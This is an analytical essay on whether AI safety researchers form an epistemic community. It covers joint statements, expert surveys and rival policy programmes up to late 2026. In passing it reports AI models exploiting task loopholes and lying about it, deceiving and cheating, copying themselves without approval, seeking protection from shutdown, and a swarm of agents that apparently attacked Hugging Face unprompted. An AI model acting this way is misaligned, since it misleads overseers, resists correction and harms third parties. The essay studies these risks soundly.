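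Haas describes comparisons in the collection between countries where expert communities were active and countries where they were not. These comparisons help to separate the experts' influence from wider trends, but they do not correct for the choice of groups, and later researchers have done little to correct for it either. Cross complains that later researchers mostly produce single case studies, and reports that Zito, a sceptic, deliberately chose the European Union as an easy test. Dunlop regards Haas's own cases as extreme examples that show the most influence experts can have.

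*When epistemic communities fail* (Löblová 2018) examines specialists in health technology assessment, the evaluation of whether medicines and other treatments are worth what they cost. Poland's government created an agency to do this work, but Czech experts who wanted one did not get it. Löblová attributes much of the difference to whether politicians wanted what the experts were offering. The Czech specialists failed even though they agreed on a particular measure, which the ecologists and the early arms controllers had not done. Their case is a reason to define epistemic communities without reference to success, and not to treat specific agreement as a source of power in itself.

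Rival communities provide a different kind of test, because a researcher has to decide where one ends and another begins. In *The development of a counter-epistemic community*, Youde (2005) studied AIDS policy in South Africa. Most specialists held that HIV causes AIDS and recommended drugs that suppress the virus. A smaller group, which President Thabo Mbeki listened to, denied or doubted that HIV was the cause and emphasised poverty and poor nutrition. Youde treats this group as a counter-epistemic community with its own account of the disease and its own prescriptions.

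Both sides said they wanted to reduce illness and death, so that goal could not distinguish them. They disagreed about policy, but their causal beliefs were enough to separate them. The same seems true of Dunlop's studies of growth hormones in cattle, in which European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently and governments used their conclusions to justify opposite policies. Scholars who identify rival communities have thus mostly separated them by their disagreements about causes or evidence. None of these cases shows how scholars would classify a group that agreed on both but split over the general approach. The invented antibiotic group contains such a split if its three dissenters accept that heavy use breeds resistance but prefer to spend public money on new drugs. The dissenters are outside the shared enterprise on the direction reading, but they are probably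 still members of the community on Dunlop's weighting of the criteria.

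## What AI safety researchers agree on

The historical cases do not settle whether experts form an epistemic community if they share a view of causes and evidence but disagree about the general approach. AI safety researchers may be such a group. The term covers people who work professionally on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, in laboratories, universities, institutes and non-profits. Their views are on public record in many joint statements, surveys and interviews, but how much they seem to agree depends on who is counted as an AI safety researcher.

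### Who belongs to the group

Haas's definition requires recognised experts. Most sciences recognise experts through university posts and peer-reviewed journals, but AI safety developed partly without these. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities.

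Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) met this problem in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination by automated systems. For AI ethics, they used the 1,770 papers in the proceedings of its two largest conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier collection with 1,397 that they gathered from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. They left out papers on other subjects, but many papers entered the collection because of where their authors worked.

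They found that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly concern possible risks from more capable systems. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They might therefore support the same disclosure rule without sharing a goal, like the animal welfare campaigner and the physicians who wanted the same ban on growth promoters.

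Some philosophers would treat the two fields as one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include a study of racial bias in hiring software. They concede that people in the field often talk as if it were narrower. Their definition may be better for organising research, but it is a poor way to identify an epistemic community, because it groups people by a very general aim and ignores their beliefs about what causes the harm.

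Laboratory staff pose a different difficulty. They know most about the newest systems, but their employers compete, like the banks whose supervisors met in Basel. Excluding them would remove much of the expertise and perhaps some of the disagreement. Haas expected shared beliefs to outweigh pressure from superiors, but whether they do here remains to be tested. It therefore makes sense to count laboratory staff as members and to treat ethics researchers as a neighbouring group that sometimes supports the same measures.

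### The "epistemic culture" study

Some researchers already call AI safety an epistemic community. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied the field's "epistemic culture", according to Princeton University's centre for information technology policy (CITP). They argue that several overlapping communities merged into one. The communities had formed around existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now).

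Ahmed and her colleagues looked at how the merged community sustains itself in four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In 2022, grants from cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to many of the organisations involved also helped sustain the community, which survived FTX's bankruptcy the same year.

They define an epistemic community as one with "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production", a phrase from a 2022 paper by Schopmans. This covers two of Haas's four criteria, principled beliefs and notions of validity. It leaves out the other two, shared causal beliefs and a shared policy enterprise, though a common fear of losing control of AI might supply the causal beliefs. They describe members turning moral claims into technical solutions and policy recommendations, but they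 asked how the community maintains itself, which they could answer without establishing whether its members recommend the same policies.

Their study is good evidence that many AI safety researchers share an outlook and a way of arguing, but it describes a narrower group than the people who now work on the subject. For example, a computer security specialist who joins a government institute to test AI models may never have read the forums or heard of longtermism.

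### Joint texts by level

Between 2023 and 2025, AI safety researchers put their names to several joint texts, including the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the Statement on AI Risk, the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Statement on Superintelligence.

| Text | Date | What signatories asked for | Who took part | Level |
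|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Research on assessing, building and controlling AI systems | About 100 researchers and officials at a conference | Practice |
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Goal |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations at launch | Direction, with a deadline |
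| Beijing statement | March 2024 | Limits on named behaviours, such as AI systems copying themselves without human approval | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Instrument |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | Scientists, politicians, celebrities and members of the public | Instrument |

The Singapore Consensus fits the practice reading almost exactly, because its contributors agreed on which problems to work on and roughly how to approach them. A researcher who wants to stop the development of advanced AI and one who works at a company building it can both want better ways to monitor a model, so agreement on a research agenda is little evidence of agreement on policy.

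The Statement on AI Risk is the clearest evidence of a shared goal. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the one-sentence statement, which compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement does not mention any means of reducing the risk.

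The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023, produced more specific demands from a much smaller group. In Beijing the scientists named several things no AI system should do, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its designers. In Venice six months later, participants asked states to prepare for emergencies together and to make developers show that a model is safe once its capabilities pass certain thresholds, but they did not choose the thresholds.

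The red-lines call is harder to classify. Its signatories asked for prohibitions and a deadline, which sounds like a policy instrument with a specific setting. But its organisers explain on the campaign's website that they do not endorse any particular red line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Their examples include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance, uncontrolled release of AI systems that can attack critical infrastructure, and systems that nobody can switch off. Someone can sign without accepting any of these. The signatories agreed on a general direction, which was to seek limits through an international agreement, much as governments in Vienna in 1985 agreed to negotiate on ozone before they agreed on controls.

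The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a specific measure, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, organised the statement. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, so the goal all five had endorsed in 2023 did not lead them to sign up to the same policy.

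The ban's first condition is also vague. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that there is no real mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and proposes that the largest AI conference create one. If he is right, and if the same holds for the safety of superintelligence, nobody can declare that the condition has been met. Signatories may therefore support anything from a pause of less than five years to a permanent ban, depending on when, if ever, they expect that declaration.

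### What came of the end-2026 deadline

The organisers of the red-lines call, led by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, asked for an operational agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Their own plan would at most have started treaty negotiations by then. They hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define others at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, the UN General Assembly might invite negotiations or a group of willing states might launch them.

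By July 2026 the campaign had more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations, and its organisers had held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six concerns arose at each: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. This suggests some agreement on what the concerns are, but the evidence comes from the organisers themselves, and participants who are all concerned about cyberattacks may still disagree about what to prohibit.

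The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a possible new UN institution. Their statement sets no thresholds and is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not listed among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

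Company heads also asked for international rules. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei called for common standards for testing models and for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, which is a specific red line. The American representative opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to concentrate on sharing good practice (both positions are in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). The next day CeSIA and The Future Society joined another group to publish AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. This was also a specific red line, and the organisers had declined to endorse any a year earlier.

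In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, to back the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies promised to give information about known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the text lacked enforcement power.

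Governments also failed to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations, but on 21 November the states meeting in Geneva agreed only to keep developing a possible accord until 2028. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Five weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines, and Guterres's timetable extended past that date.

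This outcome is weak evidence about the experts. Governments rejected or postponed limits for their own reasons, just as Czech politicians turned down health specialists who agreed on exactly what they wanted. But the campaign gave governments no list of prohibitions, so its signatories could not find out whether they would have supported the same list.

### What a signature shows

Organisers write joint texts to attract signatures. The organisers of the red-lines call considered mentioning extinction and decided against it. They explained that the word would have kept most former heads of state and most organisations from signing, and that losing "meaningful human control" was a more concrete idea for policymakers. This was politically sensible, but it means the extinction statement and the red-lines call express different degrees of alarm, and a researcher cannot add the signatures together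 as if everyone who signed supported one programme.

Signatories can also support the same statement with different aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the red-lines call, as did PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Pachocki could regard red lines as a way to continue building AI safely, while PauseAI could regard them as a step towards stopping. Disarmers and strategists likewise backed arms control in 1961 for reasons that later divided them. The red-lines organisers warn that their explanations may not match every signatory's views.

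Many signatories are not AI safety researchers. The red-lines list includes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the actor Stephen Fry and several former ministers, as well as Kate Crawford, whose work on the social effects of AI lies closer to AI ethics. Their support may impress governments, but it is not evidence that the experts agree. To learn about the experts, someone would have to remove everyone else from the list and then count how many of the remaining signatories work on the subject.

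Even a list of experts does not show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out those who refused to sign, those whose employers discouraged them and those whom nobody asked. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers sign one text and 60 sign another. Anything from 20 to 60 of them may have signed both, so majority support for each text does not guarantee majority support for the combination. Because the names are public, one can follow individuals from text to text, which is more informative than comparing totals. For example, Hinton and Bengio supported both the 2023 goal and the 2025 ban.

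Still, few people would sign the 2023 statement if they thought extinction from AI was a fantasy, so it distinguishes its signatories from researchers who consider the subject a distraction. The signatures are evidence of a shared aim, and perhaps of a shared belief that AI could cause extinction.

### Surveys and interviews

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take a survey and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey covered 50 practices for laboratories that aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

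On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each practice and only 4.6 per cent disagreed. Ninety-eight per cent supported testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models. The least popular practice, warning other laboratories before releasing a powerful model, still had an average agreement score of 0.4. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2 per cent, on whether laboratories should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones.

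The survey's results also depend on who is included in the group. The 51 respondents were 25 laboratory staff, 13 academics and 13 people from think tanks and non-profits, and the groups' average scores differed on several practices. In the table, "about" marks an average of the academic and non-profit scores, assuming that equal numbers of each answered.

| Practice | All | Laboratory staff | Everyone else |
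|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 | 0.5 | About 1.25 |
| Let laboratories scrutinise each other | 0.7 | 1.2 | About 0.25 |

Without the laboratory staff, the survey would show more support for pauses and government notification and much less for mutual scrutiny. Across all the practices taken together, laboratory staff were more favourable than the other respondents. None of the differences on a single practice was statistically significant, but with groups this small only very large ones would have been. Schuett and colleagues also warn that their sample probably favours experts they already knew. The respondents answered three and a half years ago, before most of the current laws and company safety policies existed, so the survey is better evidence of the field's early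 views than of its current ones.

Interviews from the same period show more division. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He asked how human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe and what the field should do. He concluded that the field was more split on important questions than outsiders might think.

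Some of the disagreements were about causes. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control from humans, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. Respondents were also split over whether the main danger came from the leading companies' own models or from models that anyone can download. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different.

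McLean also asked the experts what the field had done wrong, and they named opposite mistakes. Some thought it had harmed its cause by calling for an unhelpful pause in AI development. Others blamed it for supporting the leading companies and so encouraging a race. These two groups probably disagree about the general approach, and their answers are the best evidence from the period that the division went beyond details.

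McLean advises readers to take the results lightly. He chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would tend to exaggerate their disagreement. If he reports that seven respondents held a view, the other ten may not have discussed it. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation known for its pessimism, was available, and several respondents criticised it. Everyone he approached also took existential risk seriously to some degree. The sample therefore leaves out the most pessimistic researchers and those who doubt that there is a problem.

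A later survey by Severin Field covers a wider population. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the answers of 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. This idea is central to the AI takeover scenario. Field found that the experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

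Most of the 111 would agree with AI safety researchers about the goal, but many did not share, or even know, the causal beliefs behind the field's most prominent fears. Counting all of them as members would make the community appear to agree broadly on the goal but only weakly on causes. If sharing the goal is enough for membership, the community also includes far more people than anyone means by the AI safety community, unless Haas's other criteria exclude them.

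### Agreement in principle and agreement on when a rule binds

Schuett and colleagues attribute some of the agreement they found to the abstract wording of their questions. Respondents judged whether laboratories should adopt a practice without being told when, so some may have been thinking of the following year and others of the period just before artificial general intelligence. They write that the "why", "how" and "when" remained open.

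The question about pausing is the most important example. Respondents strongly supported a pause if a laboratory detects dangerous capabilities, but people can agree on a conditional rule and still disagree about what follows from it. In a hypothetical test, 100 people without scientific training attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure. Five succeed without help, and 18 succeed with help from a new AI model.

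Suppose that 20 researchers all support pausing when a model is too dangerous. Six would pause once the number of successes doubled to 10, eight would wait until it reached 25, and six until it reached 50. With 18 successes, only the first six want a pause. If four of those six would pause only if rival companies did the same, two researchers want the company to pause on its own. A survey about the principle alone would show 100 per cent support for pausing, although support is 30 per cent in this case and 10 per cent for acting alone.

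Company policies leave the same gap. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, but each company could choose its own thresholds. The organisers of the red-lines call cite OpenAI's rule that it would halt further development of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it had specified sufficient safeguards. They add that companies would need to harmonise their definitions of such levels. Without shared definitions, two companies with the same kind of rule could stop development at different points.

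Researchers can support the same prohibition but disagree about whether anything now falls under it, because words can be interpreted as flexibly as numbers. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit AI systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Suppose that AI systems write and test nearly all the code for a laboratory's next model, and an engineer who has no time to read it approves each change. One researcher will conclude that the laboratory has complied because a human authorised every step, while another will conclude that it has already violated the prohibition because nobody was really in control.

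Disagreement about when a rule binds is often a dispute over settings, the fourth level, as it was when whale biologists who shared an approach argued over quotas for each stock. But the difference can go deeper. A researcher who sets the threshold so high that no model will reach it for decades in effect opposes the measure, while one who thinks models have already passed it wants an immediate halt. These two researchers may endorse the same sentence but disagree about the direction of policy. To find out which kind of disagreement researchers have, a survey would have to describe a model and its test results and ask what the laboratory should do next.

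### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a joint scientific assessment of AI, led by Bengio. According to Bommasani, 96 experts wrote the first full edition, published in 2025, and 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated an advisory panel. More than 100 experts took part in the second edition, the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February 2026. They reviewed the capabilities and risks of AI systems and how well the available safeguards work, and left the choice of policy to governments.

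The report is therefore good evidence of shared notions of validity, because authors from many countries and disciplines agreed on which studies to rely on and how to describe the results. Bommasani notes that in the first edition they did not insist on peer review and used their own judgement of a source's originality, influence and openness about its limits. That suits a field that publishes much of its work outside journals, and it is what Haas meant by standards set within a group. However, governments nominated the panel, and some authors do not work mainly on safety, so the agreement is among a wider group than AI safety researchers.

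The report gives weaker support for shared causal beliefs. The 2025 edition records that experts differed widely over how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI, with some considering it implausible and others likely. Every author can approve that description without agreeing on how likely loss of control is.

The authors' silence on policy is not evidence either way. The organisers of the red-lines call point out that the 2026 edition recognises red lines as an emerging idea in governance, but recognising an idea is not recommending it. Bengio and the report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, both signed the call but keep their policy views out of the report, presumably because governments would not otherwise trust it. Other authors may hold the opposite views and keep quiet for the same reason.

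Bommasani distinguishes synthesizing evidence, which he thinks the report does best, from forming a consensus on policy, which it does not attempt. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly, reach conclusions by argument instead of voting, express uncertainty on fixed scales of likelihood and record dissent. A similar process for AI could establish whether experts agree that a particular measure would work, and his proposal allows for the possibility that they do not.

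Robert Watson's joint assessment of the ozone layer in 1986 avoided policy, but most of those scientists agreed on a policy direction shortly afterwards, so such an assessment can still help experts reach agreement. This was easier for ozone because the chemistry supported deep cuts in emissions. The International AI Safety Report describes a harder situation, an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out not to work, while governments that wait for better evidence may be unprepared when the harm arrives. Ozone scientists faced the same choice in the 1970s, and most of them waited for better evidence.

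## Three AI safety programmes under each reading

Some AI safety researchers and company leaders have written detailed proposals for governments and companies. These proposals are better evidence of disagreement than signatures on a joint statement, because their writers had to choose between policies. Advocates of a pause want governments to stop the development of more capable AI until people know how to make it safe. Advocates of conditional scaling want companies to continue building larger models as long as their safeguards keep up. Advocates of a national lead want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.

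### A halt by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most detailed plan for a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They expect the halt might have to last for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement's fifteen articles more briefly and informally.

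The agreement would limit the computation developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Coalition officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Companies already exceed the limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make cheating hard, governments would track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

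A limit on computation alone would soon stop working. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. On that trend, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 0.4 × 10²⁴ after two, when it would fall within the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also want governments to ban research that advances general AI capabilities, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

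They favour such drastic measures mainly because they do not expect developers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds superintelligence. Developers cannot yet stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying about it. Harder problems would probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

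MIRI's team does not recommend that the United States stop alone, because that might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Nor does it want a permanent ban. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a multi-year record of success and broadly agreed on methods that work, and strong controls on misuse were in place. The team also considers the thresholds negotiable and suggests that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

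### Scaling under conditions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that promise in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will try to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*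 quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Bank supervisors faced the same dilemma before the Basel Accord.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt it most and perhaps when outsiders would most want somebody to slow down.

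Anthropic's thresholds are also looser than MIRI's. One is reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic used to list the controls that each level required, but now asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

Of the four levels, the rewrite clearly changed the instrument, replacing a binding pledge with regular risk reports, public goals and outside review. Anthropic kept the policy's direction if that was to build with safeguards that rise with capability, but abandoned it if that was to stop whenever building becomes unsafe. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions, so the details are a poor guide to what anyone there firmly believes. The policy is also the position of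 the company's leaders, and some of its researchers may want something else.

### A national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a national lead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly match human experts by 2027 and that superintelligence might soon follow. He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from China. He also wanted the United States to keep a comfortable lead, partly because a country in a close race would have no time to be careful. He regarded alignment as unsolved but solvable.

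Anthropic has since argued for much the same thing. In a paper about two possible futures for 2028, it holds that democracies must lead in developing AI and credits export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for the company, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies whose majority owners are in restricted countries such as China.

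So one company supports both conditional scaling and a national lead, which can conflict. Spending six months on safeguards uses up six months of the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks export controls reduce the conflict, because a country that is further ahead can wait longer without losing its lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines competition with deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They also want states to use AI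 to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. Like Aschenbrenner, they care about national strength, but they oppose a bid for dominance by any state, including the United States.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because the threat of sabotage slows both sides, but argues that it could not stop progress for good and might lead to war. If AI projects became hard to hack, each side could threaten only missile strikes. In MAIM, data centres have the role that cities had in nuclear deterrence. The threat works only while they are exposed, so protecting them would undermine deterrence, as arms controllers feared missile defence would.

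### The four levels compared

Each programme appears in the table as its own advocates describe it.

| Programme | Goal | Direction | Instrument | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (MIRI) | Avoid extinction from misaligned AI | Stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe | Treaty limiting training and research | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² |
| Conditional scaling (Anthropic) | Keep catastrophic risk low and gain AI's benefits | Build, with safeguards that rise with capability | Company policies, risk reports and outside review | Thresholds such as two years of progress in one |
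| National lead (Aschenbrenner, Anthropic) | Avoid catastrophe and authoritarian dominance | Keep democracies ahead | Chip export controls and secure laboratories | Which chips, buyers and countries to restrict |
| Deterrence with competition (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Avoid a destabilising bid for AI dominance | Deter such bids while competing | Threat of sabotage | From covert hacking to strikes on data centres |

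The programmes' goals overlap, although advocates of a national lead worry about a second danger as well as the one that worries MIRI. Their directions conflict, and their choice of instruments mostly follows from those directions.

### Which disputes are about causes

MIRI's leaders argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the case for a treaty needs two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, and finds that the book argues for these far less fully. A researcher could accept the danger but reject either claim, and so not support a treaty.

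| Question | Advocates of a halt | Amodei and Anthropic | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does alignment need? | Many years, perhaps decades | Another year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Causal |
| Would a rival comply? | Probably, if leaders understood the risk and could verify compliance | Stopping is infeasible, though some coordination is possible | Causal |
| Does a careful company reduce risk by building? | It adds to the race | It raises standards across the industry | Causal |
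| How much risk is acceptable? | Even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is too much | The risk can be made very small, and the benefits are great | Mostly causal, partly about values |
| How long should a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next? | Far longer than Anthropic proposes | 14 days now, 60 to 90 by law | Setting |

The two sides disagree about alignment partly because they disagree about what researchers can learn from today's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he thinks researchers could now use extra time well. MIRI's team expects the hardest problems to arise only in systems too capable to study safely. If that is right,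 time spent on current models helps less than Amodei hopes.

Recent events show that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a halt now, which MIRI's team concedes, but they do little to settle whether either would keep an agreement if it came to want one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI would take over the world as a "hoax". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have, however, agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

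Less of the dispute over acceptable risk comes from a difference in values than first appears. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and they regard 10 per cent as unacceptable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does not defend a risk of that size. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do and that the right choices can make it very small. Values still matter to some extent, because he gives great weight to the diseases that AI might cure and the people who would die waiting.

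People with identical values can favour opposite policies. Suppose two researchers want only to minimise the chance of catastrophe. Both think that a treaty would leave a 2 per cent risk if it worked, and that if it failed, a careless rival would build superintelligence first, with a 50 per cent risk. They give the treaty an even chance of working, so the overall risk of trying it is 26 per cent. One researcher prefers the treaty because they think alignment is so hard that even a careful developer would run a 40 per cent risk. The other puts that risk at 5 per cent and so prefers to build carefully.

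They could agree again if their estimates of China changed. The researcher who finds alignment hard should back the treaty if its chance of success is above about 21 per cent, while the optimist should back it only above about 94 per cent. Neither would be reasoning badly, and evidence about China alone would change the optimist's mind only if it were overwhelming.

### Whether pacing narrowed the gap

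In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

On 12 September Amodei went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. He had become worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He said pacing progress did not mean halting model training.

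Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, with five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing and a limit on how fast companies use new models to build their successors. The law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait at once. It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

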